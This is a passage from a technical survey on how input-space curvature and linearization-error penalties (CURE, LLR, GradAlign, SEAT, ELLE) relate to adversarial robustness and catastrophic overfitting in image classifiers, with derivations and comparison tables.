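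For example, suppose the gap is linear, with a value of 2 at the data point and a gradient of norm 4. A step of h = 0.5 in the direction of the loss gradient reduces the gap to 0, and the penalty is 2.32. With a gradient norm of 1, the same step reduces the gap only to 1.5, and the penalty is 0.004, which is 580 times smaller. The distance to the boundary grows from 0.5 to 2, but this gain in robustness comes entirely from the smaller slope.

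Qin and colleagues prove a related result for networks with any number of classes. If the cross-entropy loss is nearly linear within a given radius, its slope there must also be small, provided that the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability and the logits are close to linear. So a penalty on the curvature of the loss is partly a penalty on its slope.

### Normalized curvature

A smaller Hessian norm may therefore reflect only a smaller gradient norm. Srinivas and colleagues correct for this with normalized curvature, which divides the Hessian norm by the gradient norm.

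Their measurements show why the correction is needed. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the gradient and Hessian norms of the loss were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the normalized curvature differed by only about 2.5%. The likely reason is the factor σ(−F), which multiplies both the gradient and the Hessian. This factor is tiny on training images because the network classifies them very confidently, but it cancels in the ratio.

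The ratio doesn't remove every effect of the slope, though. For a linear logit gap, the Hessian norm of the loss is σ(F)σ(−F)‖∇F‖² and its gradient norm is σ(−F)‖∇F‖, so the normalized curvature of the loss is

σ(F)·‖∇F‖.

At a confidently classified image, this quantity is almost exactly the slope of the logit gap. Multiplying the logits by ten makes it about ten times larger, although the gap stays linear and the boundary does not move. Dividing by the gradient norm removes only the scale of the function being measured, so removing the scale of the logits requires measuring the logit gap.

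This may explain why a penalty on the gradient norm alone also cut normalized curvature by two thirds, even though the measure was meant to ignore the size of the gradient. The result surprised Srinivas and colleagues, who give a similar explanation, pointing to a term in the loss Hessian that depends strongly on the gradients of the logits.

### Networks with low curvature by design

Instead of measuring curvature at each image, Srinivas and colleagues limit it through the network's layers. The idea is easiest to see with functions of one variable. If f applies f₁, then f₂ and so on up to f_L, its derivative is the product of the layers' derivatives. Taking the logarithm and differentiating again gives

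f″/f′ = Σᵢ (fᵢ″/fᵢ′) · f₁′f₂′···fᵢ₋₁′.

The size of the left side is the normalized curvature of f. Each layer contributes its own normalized curvature, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. For layers with many neurons, the equation becomes an upper bound that also contains the layer widths. Linear layers have no curvature, so a penalty only has to control the curvature of the activations and how much the linear layers stretch their inputs.

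For the activation they use a centred softplus,

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(βt)) / 2).

The activation function's normalized curvature never exceeds β. For large β the function is close to a ReLU, and as β approaches zero it becomes the straight line t/2. Ordinary softplus would not work here because its value at t = 0 grows without limit as β approaches zero. The network learns a separate β for each layer, and training penalizes large values of β.

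Spectral normalization keeps the other layers from stretching their inputs by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any vector. Batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals between layers, needed a looser limit because training tended to fail without some stretching. Each has a learned cap on how much it can stretch its input, and the cap is also penalized. Without such limits, the network could offset a smaller β with larger weights.

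An epoch took about 160 seconds, far less than with CURE. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over two runs. The attack is PGD within an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 or 0.2, and the gradient and curvature are of the loss on test images.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
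| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Both | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature network kept its accuracy on original images, at 77.3% compared with 77.4%. But cutting normalized curvature by about three quarters raised robust accuracy by only about two points, while the gradient penalty raised it by more than 20.

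Srinivas and colleagues also prove that when the loss is roughly quadratic, a perturbation of length r can raise it by at most about r‖∇ℓ‖(1 + rC), where C is the normalized curvature. At r = 0.1, the table's averages give the low-curvature network a limit less than a third of the ordinary network's. This comparison is only approximate, because the bound applies to single images rather than averages. Still, the low-curvature network gains only two points of robust accuracy, so the bound is probably far from tight here.

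### Hessian, activation and higher-order penalties

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* penalizes the Hessian H of each logit gap directly, which avoids the curvature that the loss function adds. For every image and rival class, training uses ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the direction v that maximizes ‖Hv‖, then adds the resulting ‖Hv‖ to a penalty on the gap's gradient. The products Hv are exact, and each takes about as much computation as a backward pass. The method needs second derivatives, so the networks use the smooth activation Swish, t·σ(t), instead of ReLU.

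The paper criticizes CURE's choice of direction. On an undefended digit classifier, the curvature along the gradient was often well below the true maximum. But that comparison used the Hessian of the logit gap, and CURE uses the Hessian of the loss. The Hessian of the loss has an additional term that is largest along the gradient of the gap, so the gradient may be a better guide to the curvature of the loss than to that of the gap.

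The tests used a small convolutional network and only two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). On MNIST, the Hessian penalty beat both the gradient penalty alone and adversarial training, but only at radii above 4. These appear to be ℓ2 radii, in which case a radius of 4 lets an attacker turn 16 pixels from black to white, enough to redraw part of a digit. On Fashion-MNIST, the method again beat the gradient penalty but did worse than adversarial training up to radius 4.

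Another approach limits the second derivative of the activation function. Yu and colleagues varied how sharply three families of smooth activations, including softplus and Swish, bend at zero. They trained ResNet-18 and a WideResNet with these activations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three adversarial training methods. Robust accuracy was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. With one of the training methods on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 51.37% with ReLU and 54.79% with the best smooth activation. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but in every comparison robust accuracy rose and then fell as the largest second derivative increased.

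The range from 4 to 10 is unlikely to be a general rule. All three families have the form σ_α(t) = σ₁(αt)/α, so a network can compute exactly the same function with a different α if the weights before the activation are multiplied by some factor and those after it are divided by the same factor. Only the second derivative of the activation changes. The preferred range must therefore come from how training sets the weights, and it may change with the initialization or the weight penalty. The second derivative also doesn't explain the results for other activations. GELU and ELU have similar maximum second derivatives, 0.8 and 1.0, but their robust accuracies were 51.69% and 43.11%.

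Yu and colleagues explain the optimum by how flat the loss is as the weights change, which they measured in networks without adversarial training. This loss surface is different from the one around an input, so their results are not direct evidence about input curvature, but they do suggest that less bending is not always better. Ordinary accuracy also fell when the second derivative was below about 4, which the researchers attribute to the networks being too close to linear.

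Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, uses derivatives beyond the second. The curvature rate is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the norm of the nth derivative, usually for n from 1 to 4. With only the first two derivatives, this slope would be the logarithm of the normalized curvature. Like normalized curvature, it doesn't depend on the scale of the function but does depend on the input units. The dependence on units makes it hard to compare values across datasets, although Poschl interprets the differences between datasets as a property of the data.

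Poschl's penalty discourages large derivatives of several orders. On Two Moons, a toy dataset of points in the plane with 30% of the labels deliberately wrong, it lowered the curvature rate from 1.59 to 0.94 while test error rose only from 32.25% to 32.47%. On MNIST, confidence matched accuracy slightly better in the penalized network than in a network trained to be flat in its weights, but training took 2.7 times as long. Poschl did not test adversarial robustness.

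### Are networks too linear or too curved?

The success of CURE seems to contradict the best-known explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation "currently generally accepted". But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that making the loss more linear makes a network more robust.

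Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. Suppose the classifier has n inputs and weights with an average size of m. If an attacker changes every input by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by εmn, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation is ε for any n. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, ε = 0.25 and weights of size 0.05, the score falls by 9.8. Random changes of the same size would partly cancel and typically shift the score by only about 0.35.

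They confirmed this with logistic regression, which has a linear logit gap. Their classifier for threes and sevens made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. So a classifier can be vulnerable without any curvature. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents the same argument for linear classifiers, but adds that if the true classes also have a linear boundary, that boundary must be farther from the input than the classifier's. Otherwise the perturbation may also change the true class, in which case the classifier's new answer would be correct.

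This argument is about slope and doesn't involve curvature. For an ℓ∞ perturbation, the linear margin estimate is the gap divided by the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, and this norm is exactly mn for a linear classifier. Many small weights add up to a large norm, which makes the distance short. The argument is compatible with the theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which covers the case where the slope stays fixed and the curvature of the loss increases.

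Goodfellow and colleagues recommended a different remedy, more nonlinear models, because a linear model cannot give different outputs at different training points while staying constant near each one. Their example was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near a learned centre. FGSM still fooled it on 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. They also tried deeper networks with quadratic units, but those that resisted attacks had high error on the training data.

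The logit gap has to curve to stay constant near the data, but the margin can be large without that. Suppose two images of different classes are 10 apart, with logit gaps of 2 and −2. If the gap falls linearly from one to the other with a slope of 0.4, and does not change in any other direction, the boundary is 5 away from each image, which is as far as it can be from both. A linear gap is dangerous only if it is much steeper than it needs to be, usually in directions that have little to do with the difference between the images, so "too steep" would describe the problem better than "too linear".

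*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation on other grounds. It counts how many of a ReLU network's linear regions a line crosses. Lines in FGSM directions crossed significantly more regions than lines in random directions, and the original image and its adversarial example lay in different regions. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation.

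The finding refutes the literal claim that both images lie on the same flat piece. But the number of creases does not show how much the function bends, since it may bend only slightly at each one. Moving all the pixels in the most effective direction also changes the inputs to the hidden units more than random noise does, so it should cross more creases. The slope argument holds as long as the gap keeps falling fast enough to reach zero.

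The one-step and 20-step attacks on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 suggest that ordinary networks are both too steep and too curved, and they give a rough idea of how much each factor contributes. The single straight step lowered accuracy by about 57 points, so the slope at the image was enough to find an adversarial example for more than half of all test images. Most of the others required the 20-step attack, which follows the gradient as it changes.

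### Does low curvature cause robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues regard CURE as evidence that low curvature causes robustness. They reduced curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples, and robust accuracy rose as curvature fell. They therefore call the reduction in curvature "a driving effect" of adversarial training rather than a by-product.

An intervention of this kind is better evidence than a correlation only if it changes nothing else that matters, and CURE also changes the slope. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, CURE and the simple gradient penalty both reduced the average gradient norm from 19.7 to 8.9. They gave almost the same robust accuracy, although CURE's normalized curvature was higher (116 compared with 89). CURE's robustness in that experiment could therefore come almost entirely from the smaller slope.

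The first four rows of the same table come closer to separating the two causes. The low-curvature network and the one with a gradient penalty had similar normalized curvatures, but the second had less than half the gradient norm and its robust accuracy at radius 0.1 was 21 points higher. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty cut normalized curvature from 89 to 25 and left the gradient norm about the same. This raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at radius 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. Low curvature therefore appears to help more as the radius grows, though much less than a small slope does. The growth with radius is expected, because the effect of curvature on the logit gap increases with the square of the distance and the effect of slope only in proportion to it.

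The radii in the table are short. With pixels on a scale of 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.7, almost nine times the largest radius if the table uses the same scale. Curvature could matter much more at that distance, because a small gradient at the image offers little protection if the gradient can grow quickly on the way to the boundary. Reducing the gradient at the image may therefore work over long distances only when curvature is also low.

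The table may also understate the effect of curvature because it reports the normalized curvature of the loss, which falls when a network's logits shrink. The low-curvature design limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which could easily make the logits smaller. Part of the drop from 271 to 70 might then be a change of scale, which doesn't affect the boundary, and the logit gap may have become only a little straighter. Measuring the normalized curvature of the gap in the same networks would show whether this happened. Settling the question of cause at the usual attack radius of 8/255 would require training networks with similar logit gaps and slopes but different curvatures, then attacking them at that radius.

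## Training penalties on departure from linearity

CURE compares the loss gradient at two points a fixed distance apart. Other penalties measure how far the loss departs from linearity within the attack radius. Researchers designed most of these to fix a failure of low-compute adversarial training, in which the loss becomes so curved that the training attack no longer finds adversarial examples.

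### Two ways to resist a one-step attack

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every attack step needs another backward pass. Single-step adversarial training uses FGSM instead, so it only minimizes the loss at one perturbed point per image. Training can lower the loss at that point by lowering it throughout the allowed radius, which makes the network robust. But it can also curve the loss surface so that the FGSM step lands on a point with low loss while the loss stays high elsewhere in the radius.

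The linearization error distinguishes these cases. Let γ be the largest linearization error of the loss within the radius:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

The loss cannot exceed ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ anywhere within the radius, and at the FGSM point it is at least ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ − γ. The loss at the FGSM point is therefore within 2γ of the maximum, so a network that resists FGSM but not stronger attacks must have a large γ. At a misclassified point, the correct class has probability at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If such a point exists within the radius and the loss at the FGSM point is only 0.1, γ must be at least about 0.3.

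Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the second outcome a "degenerate global minimum" of single-step training. They found it in an Inception v3 trained for ImageNet on a variant of FGSM that steps toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. On 1,000 test images, the loss this attack reached was 19% of the loss a multi-step attack reached for an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. (The paper says the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but then 7% would be an improvement, so the figures are presumably shares of the optimum.) The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

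The adversarially trained network was steeper near the images than the ordinary network, with an average gradient norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10. Its gradients were large but misleading, whereas in masking by saturation the gradients nearly vanish.

The problem appeared when the network was tested on perturbations computed from an undefended Inception v4, which produced an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed from the network's own gradient. The perturbations from its own gradient were also weak against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3, so the network had not merely memorized how to resist its own attack. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer wanted. Their remedy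 is to train on perturbations computed from other, fixed networks, which the network being trained can't influence.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The change, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting, can be very sudden. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks it in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average PGD loss was at most 5% above the average FGSM loss. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the loss became much less linear around the test images.

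Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point within the radius helps prevent the collapse, and suggested that it does so by making the perturbations more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the diversity from PGD training, forcing every pixel change to be exactly +8/255 or −8/255. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so diversity was not needed.

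They argue that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. With the recommended settings, the average perturbation is about as long as one that changes every pixel by 7/255 instead of 8/255. The linearization error grows roughly with the square of the length, so the shorter perturbation reduces the error by nearly a quarter. If they are right, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work equally well, and it did. When they stopped training before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.4% with a plain step of 7/255, 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with a plain step of 8/255. But the random start only delays collapse to larger radii. It raised the largest usable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

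More attack steps also prevent the collapse. Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and measured γ on the training images, using a 50-step search for the largest error. They measured robust accuracy with their strongest attack, which targets each incorrect class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | Size of γ | Accuracy on original images | Robust accuracy |
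|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

The values of γ are accurate only to an order of magnitude. An error of 10 is very large for this loss, since a loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.005%. Training with two steps failed as completely as training with one, so the problem is not confined to single-step training. Using more than four steps brought almost no improvement.

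### The local linearity regularizer

If training with many steps works because it keeps the loss nearly linear, one could penalize γ directly and use fewer steps. Qin and colleagues' local linearity regularizer, LLR, does this. They justify it with a bound that holds for every δ within the radius:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

To prove it, we add and subtract δᵀ∇ℓ(x) on the left. This splits the change in the loss into the part the gradient predicts and the linearization error, which is at most γ. If both parts are small, no perturbation within the radius can raise the loss much.

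The training objective contains both parts:

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearization error, and λ and μ are weights. For each batch of images, training then works as follows:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the radius.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase the linearization error, moving δ back into the radius whenever it strays outside.
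3. Use the final δ as δ*, compute the objective, and update the network's weights to reduce it.

LLR searches for the point where the linearization error is largest. The search needs a random start because the gradient of the error with respect to δ is, up to sign, ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x), which is zero at δ = 0. CURE penalizes the length of this same difference at one chosen point instead of searching.

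The last term of the objective doesn't quite match the bound. Limiting the loss everywhere within the radius would require penalizing the largest value of |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, which is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. LLR penalizes |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| only at δ*, and the loss could be steep in another direction. A small γ reduces this problem because it also limits the slope in every direction.

### Why a small linearization error limits the slope

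Qin and colleagues show this for cross-entropy using the Gauss–Newton approximation, which keeps the curvature of the loss function but treats the logits as linear. Suppose that a perturbation δ changes the logit of class i by a_i. Let p_i be the probability that the network gives class i at x, let y be the correct class, and let ā = Σ p_i a_i be the average change, weighted by these probabilities. Differentiating the loss once and twice along δ gives

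δᵀ∇ℓ(x) = ā − a_y,

second-order term = ½ Σ p_i (a_i − ā)².

The second-order term is half the variance of the logit changes. One term in the sum is p_y(a_y − ā)², which is p_y times the squared slope, and the other terms cannot be negative. The second-order term is therefore at least ½p_y(δᵀ∇ℓ(x))². Since it equals the linearization error apart from a remainder r,

|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2(γ + |r|) / p_y).

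This argument gives the same bound as the paper in fewer steps. A steep loss must also curve, because the logit changes that raise it also have a large variance. With p_y = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and no remainder, the first-order increase in the loss is at most 0.47. The loss at x is 0.11, so it stays below 0.11 + 0.47 + 0.1 = 0.68 within the radius. This is just under log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the image has no adversarial example there.

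The remainder is the weak part of the argument, as it contains all higher-order terms and any curvature of the logits themselves. One can avoid it by using the fact that cross-entropy is never negative. If δ is within the radius, so is −δ, and therefore

0 ≤ ℓ(x − δ) ≤ ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + γ.

So δᵀ∇ℓ(x) is at most ℓ(x) + γ. A nearly linear loss cannot rise steeply in one direction, because it would then have to fall below zero in the opposite one. Putting this into the earlier bound gives

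ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2(ℓ(x) + γ),

for any network and without approximation. An image is safe within the radius if ℓ(x) + γ is below ½ log 2, about 0.35. In the example this sum is 0.21, so the image is safe by a comfortable margin. A penalty on linearization error can therefore produce robustness when combined with the ordinary loss, even without a separate term for the slope.

Training with the local linearity regularizer (LLR) does not make the linear margin estimate accurate for robustly classified images, which matter most, because LLR penalizes linear approximation errors only within the attack radius. The decision boundary for these images lies outside that radius, so the estimate still has to extrapolate across a region where training did not penalize curvature.

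### What LLR achieved

Qin and colleagues compared LLR with adversarial training and with TRADES, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 they trained all the networks themselves, with softplus activations. These are the robust accuracies:

| Test | Adversarial training | TRADES | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, WideResNet-28-8 | 48.8% | 49.5% | 51.1% |
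| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, WideResNet-40-8 | 49.8% | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet at 4/255, ResNet-152 | 39.7% | – | 47.0% |
| ImageNet at 16/255, ResNet-152 | 6.3% | – | 6.1% |

At the smaller ImageNet radius, LLR was also more accurate than adversarial training on original images, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. Training took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU processors, while adversarial training took 36 hours. At the larger radius, LLR lost its advantage, and its accuracy on original images was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for a published adversarially trained network.

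The fivefold saving applies to ImageNet at 4/255, where LLR used two search steps and adversarial training used 30. On CIFAR-10, the LLR network that reached 52.8% used 15 steps, so it probably required at least as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also say that LLR and PGD training require comparable amounts of computation.

The CIFAR-10 ranking also depends on the attack. Under an attack that always targets the strongest rival class, the adversarially trained WideResNet-40-8 led LLR by 55.3% to 55.0%. LLR took the lead only when the attack targeted each rival class separately. This stronger attack would have taken days on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the ImageNet figures come from the weaker one, on 1,000 test images. If the pattern on CIFAR-10 carries over, the stronger attack would increase LLR's lead.

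Most of that lead seems to come from the slope term. Without it, robust accuracy fell from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, only 0.6 and 1.6 points above adversarial training. The linearity penalty improves robustness by itself, as the theory predicts, but penalizing the slope explicitly improved it more. This is consistent with the experiments on low-curvature networks, where a smaller slope also helped more than lower curvature did.

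These were leading results in 2019 but no longer are. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote that regularizers proposed as alternatives to adversarial training, including LLR, had not made networks more robust than adversarial training does. This contradicts the comparison by Qin and colleagues, but the CIFAR-10 lead is small enough to depend on tuning. Qin and colleagues' own retrained version of adversarial training was four points more robust than the published network. The 54.8% that Yu and colleagues reported in 2026 came from a ResNet-18, a much smaller network.

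### Searching for the largest error

LLR shares a weakness with adversarial training because both look for the worst point by following gradients. The search gives only a lower limit on γ. The bounds above hold for the true γ, so using the search's estimate in them guarantees nothing if the search misses the largest error. Training could also lower the penalty by making the error harder for the search to find instead of reducing it.

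Qin and colleagues tested very short searches on CIFAR-10, without the slope term:

| Steps | Adversarial training | LLR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 44.5% |

LLR works with two steps during training, but adversarial training does not. To check for departures from linearity that two steps could miss, "Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" reports a second search for γ on the test images, using 50 steps. The values were similar to those of a network trained on 20-step attacks, which is fairly good evidence that the two-step LLR network's loss was close to linear.

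LLR also fails with only one step. The resulting network classified 93.0% of original images correctly but had almost no robustness, much like an undefended network. A single step from a random start apparently finds errors too small to force the network to change.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept single-step adversarial training and added a penalty that keeps FGSM effective. FGSM needs only the direction of the gradient to stay the same across the radius, so they measure gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The penalty, GradAlign, is a weight times

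1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where η changes each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε. The penalty is zero if the two gradients are parallel.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give another reason why this should help. For an ℓ2 radius, and assuming that the loss is convex there, the best perturbation satisfies

δ = ε∇ℓ(x + δ) / ‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖.

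One can look for a solution by starting at δ = 0 and repeatedly substituting the current δ into the right side of the equation. The first round gives the one-step attack. If the gradient at that point has the same direction as the gradient at x, the second round changes nothing and one step is enough. The rounds converge if 2ε‖∇²ℓ‖/‖∇ℓ(x)‖ is less than 1, so normalized curvature times twice the radius determines whether a short attack can work.

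Because the cosine ignores the gradient's length, GradAlign avoids one complication of CURE and LLR. With two classes and a linear logit gap, the loss gradient changes in length but not in direction, so the alignment is exactly 1 and there is nothing to penalize. But the cosine also misses curvature that can ruin a linear margin estimate. In the earlier example of a flat boundary with a logit gap of s³, all the gradients are parallel, yet the linear estimate is only a third of the true distance. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive the general rule for a closely related measure. For a short step α in direction v, the misalignment is approximately

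½α²‖h‖²,

where h is the part of Hv/‖∇ℓ‖ perpendicular to the gradient and H is the Hessian of the loss. Changes parallel to the gradient drop out. GradAlign can therefore make FGSM reliable without making distance estimates reliable.

The main drawback is the extra computation needed to differentiate the input gradients with respect to the weights during training. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255, using a PreAct ResNet-18. Their own method, SEAT, adds half the linearization error at the attacked point to the single-step training loss. One version also uses flooding, which stops the classification loss from falling below a set level.

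| Training | Minutes per epoch | Epochs | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.3 | 80 | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 1.3 | 30 | 41.5% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 3.3 | 30 | 44.1% |
| SEAT | 1.5 | 30 | 44.3% |
| SEAT with flooding | 1.5 | 30 | 45.8% |
| 7-step PGD | 5.4 | 100 | 43.4% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 13.2 | 100 | 46.4% |

Each epoch took about 2.5 times as long with GradAlign as with plain FGSM, but GradAlign was still faster than PGD training. SEAT was equally robust and took much less time to train. It succeeds with one step where LLR failed, perhaps because SEAT also trains on the perturbed images. Li and Yu claim that SEAT matches a 10-step method with 3% of the computation, but this depends on training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Per epoch, SEAT takes 11% as long as TRADES.

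### ELLE

Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed ELLE, short for efficient local linearity enforcement, to avoid differentiating input gradients altogether. It picks two random points a and b within the radius and a random number t between 0 and 1, then penalizes the square of

ℓ((1 − t)a + tb) − (1 − t)ℓ(a) − tℓ(b).

ELLE computes the difference between the loss at a point a + t(b − a) on the line from a to b and the linear interpolation of the losses at a and b. This difference is zero for a linear loss. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H, it equals −½t(1 − t)(b − a)ᵀH(b − a), so ELLE measures curvature using only values of the loss.

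ELLE's use of a random line is also a limitation, because a random direction picks up little of the curvature when the loss curves strongly in only a few directions. LLR searches for the worst direction, which takes more computation per image but should find curvature that ELLE mostly misses. ELLE still requires three extra passes through the network for each training image, and Teymourian and colleagues found that it needed substantially more computation or memory than the fastest methods.

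Recent comparisons suggest that ELLE is also less dependable than GradAlign on CIFAR-10. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists results from a benchmark of fast methods, all at 8/255. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 16.6 ± 0.5% | 14.9 ± 3.8% |
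| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 25.4 ± 0.1% | 17.9 ± 0.2% |
| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 21.2 ± 2.4% | 18.8 ± 0.2% |
| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 21.4 ± 0.2% | 17.0 ± 0.1% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 26.9 ± 0.2% | 19.8 ± 0.2% |

FGSM does not score zero here because the benchmark keeps the weights that did best in validation, which usually come from before the collapse.

The large spread for ELLE on CIFAR-10 suggests that a run failed. If there were three runs, the figures fit two at about 47% and one at 3%. A second attack in the same benchmark gave 39.8 ± 12.8%, which fits two runs at 47% and one at 25%. Both estimates put the two better runs at about 47%, which makes this guess plausible. If so, ELLE is about as good as GradAlign when a run succeeds, but some runs fail.

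The choice of dataset can reverse the ranking. ELLE beat GradAlign on Tiny-ImageNet, and Teymourian and colleagues report that it stayed robust on difficult medical images where many fast methods failed. On PathMNIST, one of these medical datasets, the accuracy of two recent single-step methods fell below 2% under AutoAttack. The researchers searched for better settings for the earlier methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

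### Is lost linearity a cause or a symptom?

GradAlign and SEAT prevent catastrophic overfitting by keeping the loss close to linear, which suggests that departure from linearity causes the overfitting. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) argues instead that the network first overfits to single-step perturbations, and that this overfitting makes the linear approximation unreliable.

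The 2γ bound implies that FGSM can miss the worst loss by a large amount only if γ is large, so catastrophic overfitting cannot happen while the loss stays nearly linear. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. The loss can curve somewhat without causing catastrophic overfitting, as long as it remains fairly high at the FGSM point.

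The order of events fits this account. In an FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues measured batch by batch, gradient alignment began to fall near batch 3,775, but the accuracies under FGSM and PGD separated visibly only near batch 3,825. ELLE's measure reacted later than alignment. Pan tracked the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction in three runs. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. But the earlier fall in alignment and the cosine need not reflect a separate cause. Accuracy changes only when a perturbed image crosses the boundary, so gradual bending of the loss would show up in the cosine first anyway.

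Several methods prevent the collapse without penalizing nonlinearity. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) first simplifies GradAlign by aligning the logits instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. It then removes the alignment and keeps only random noise on the images, which still worked. SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the attack's step length to the curvature it encounters. An explicit penalty is therefore unnecessary, but the networks may still have stayed close to linear.

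Mehouachi and Jabari propose a different cause. They observed the collapse in training with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 but not with an ℓ2 radius of 32/255, and they attribute it to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount even if only a few have large gradients. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation predicts the same result, so the comparison does not separate the effect of gradient concentration from that of curvature. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, while the ℓ2 radius is only 0.13. The ℓ∞ perturbations were therefore 14 times as long, and for a given curvature the linearization error would be almost 200 times as large.

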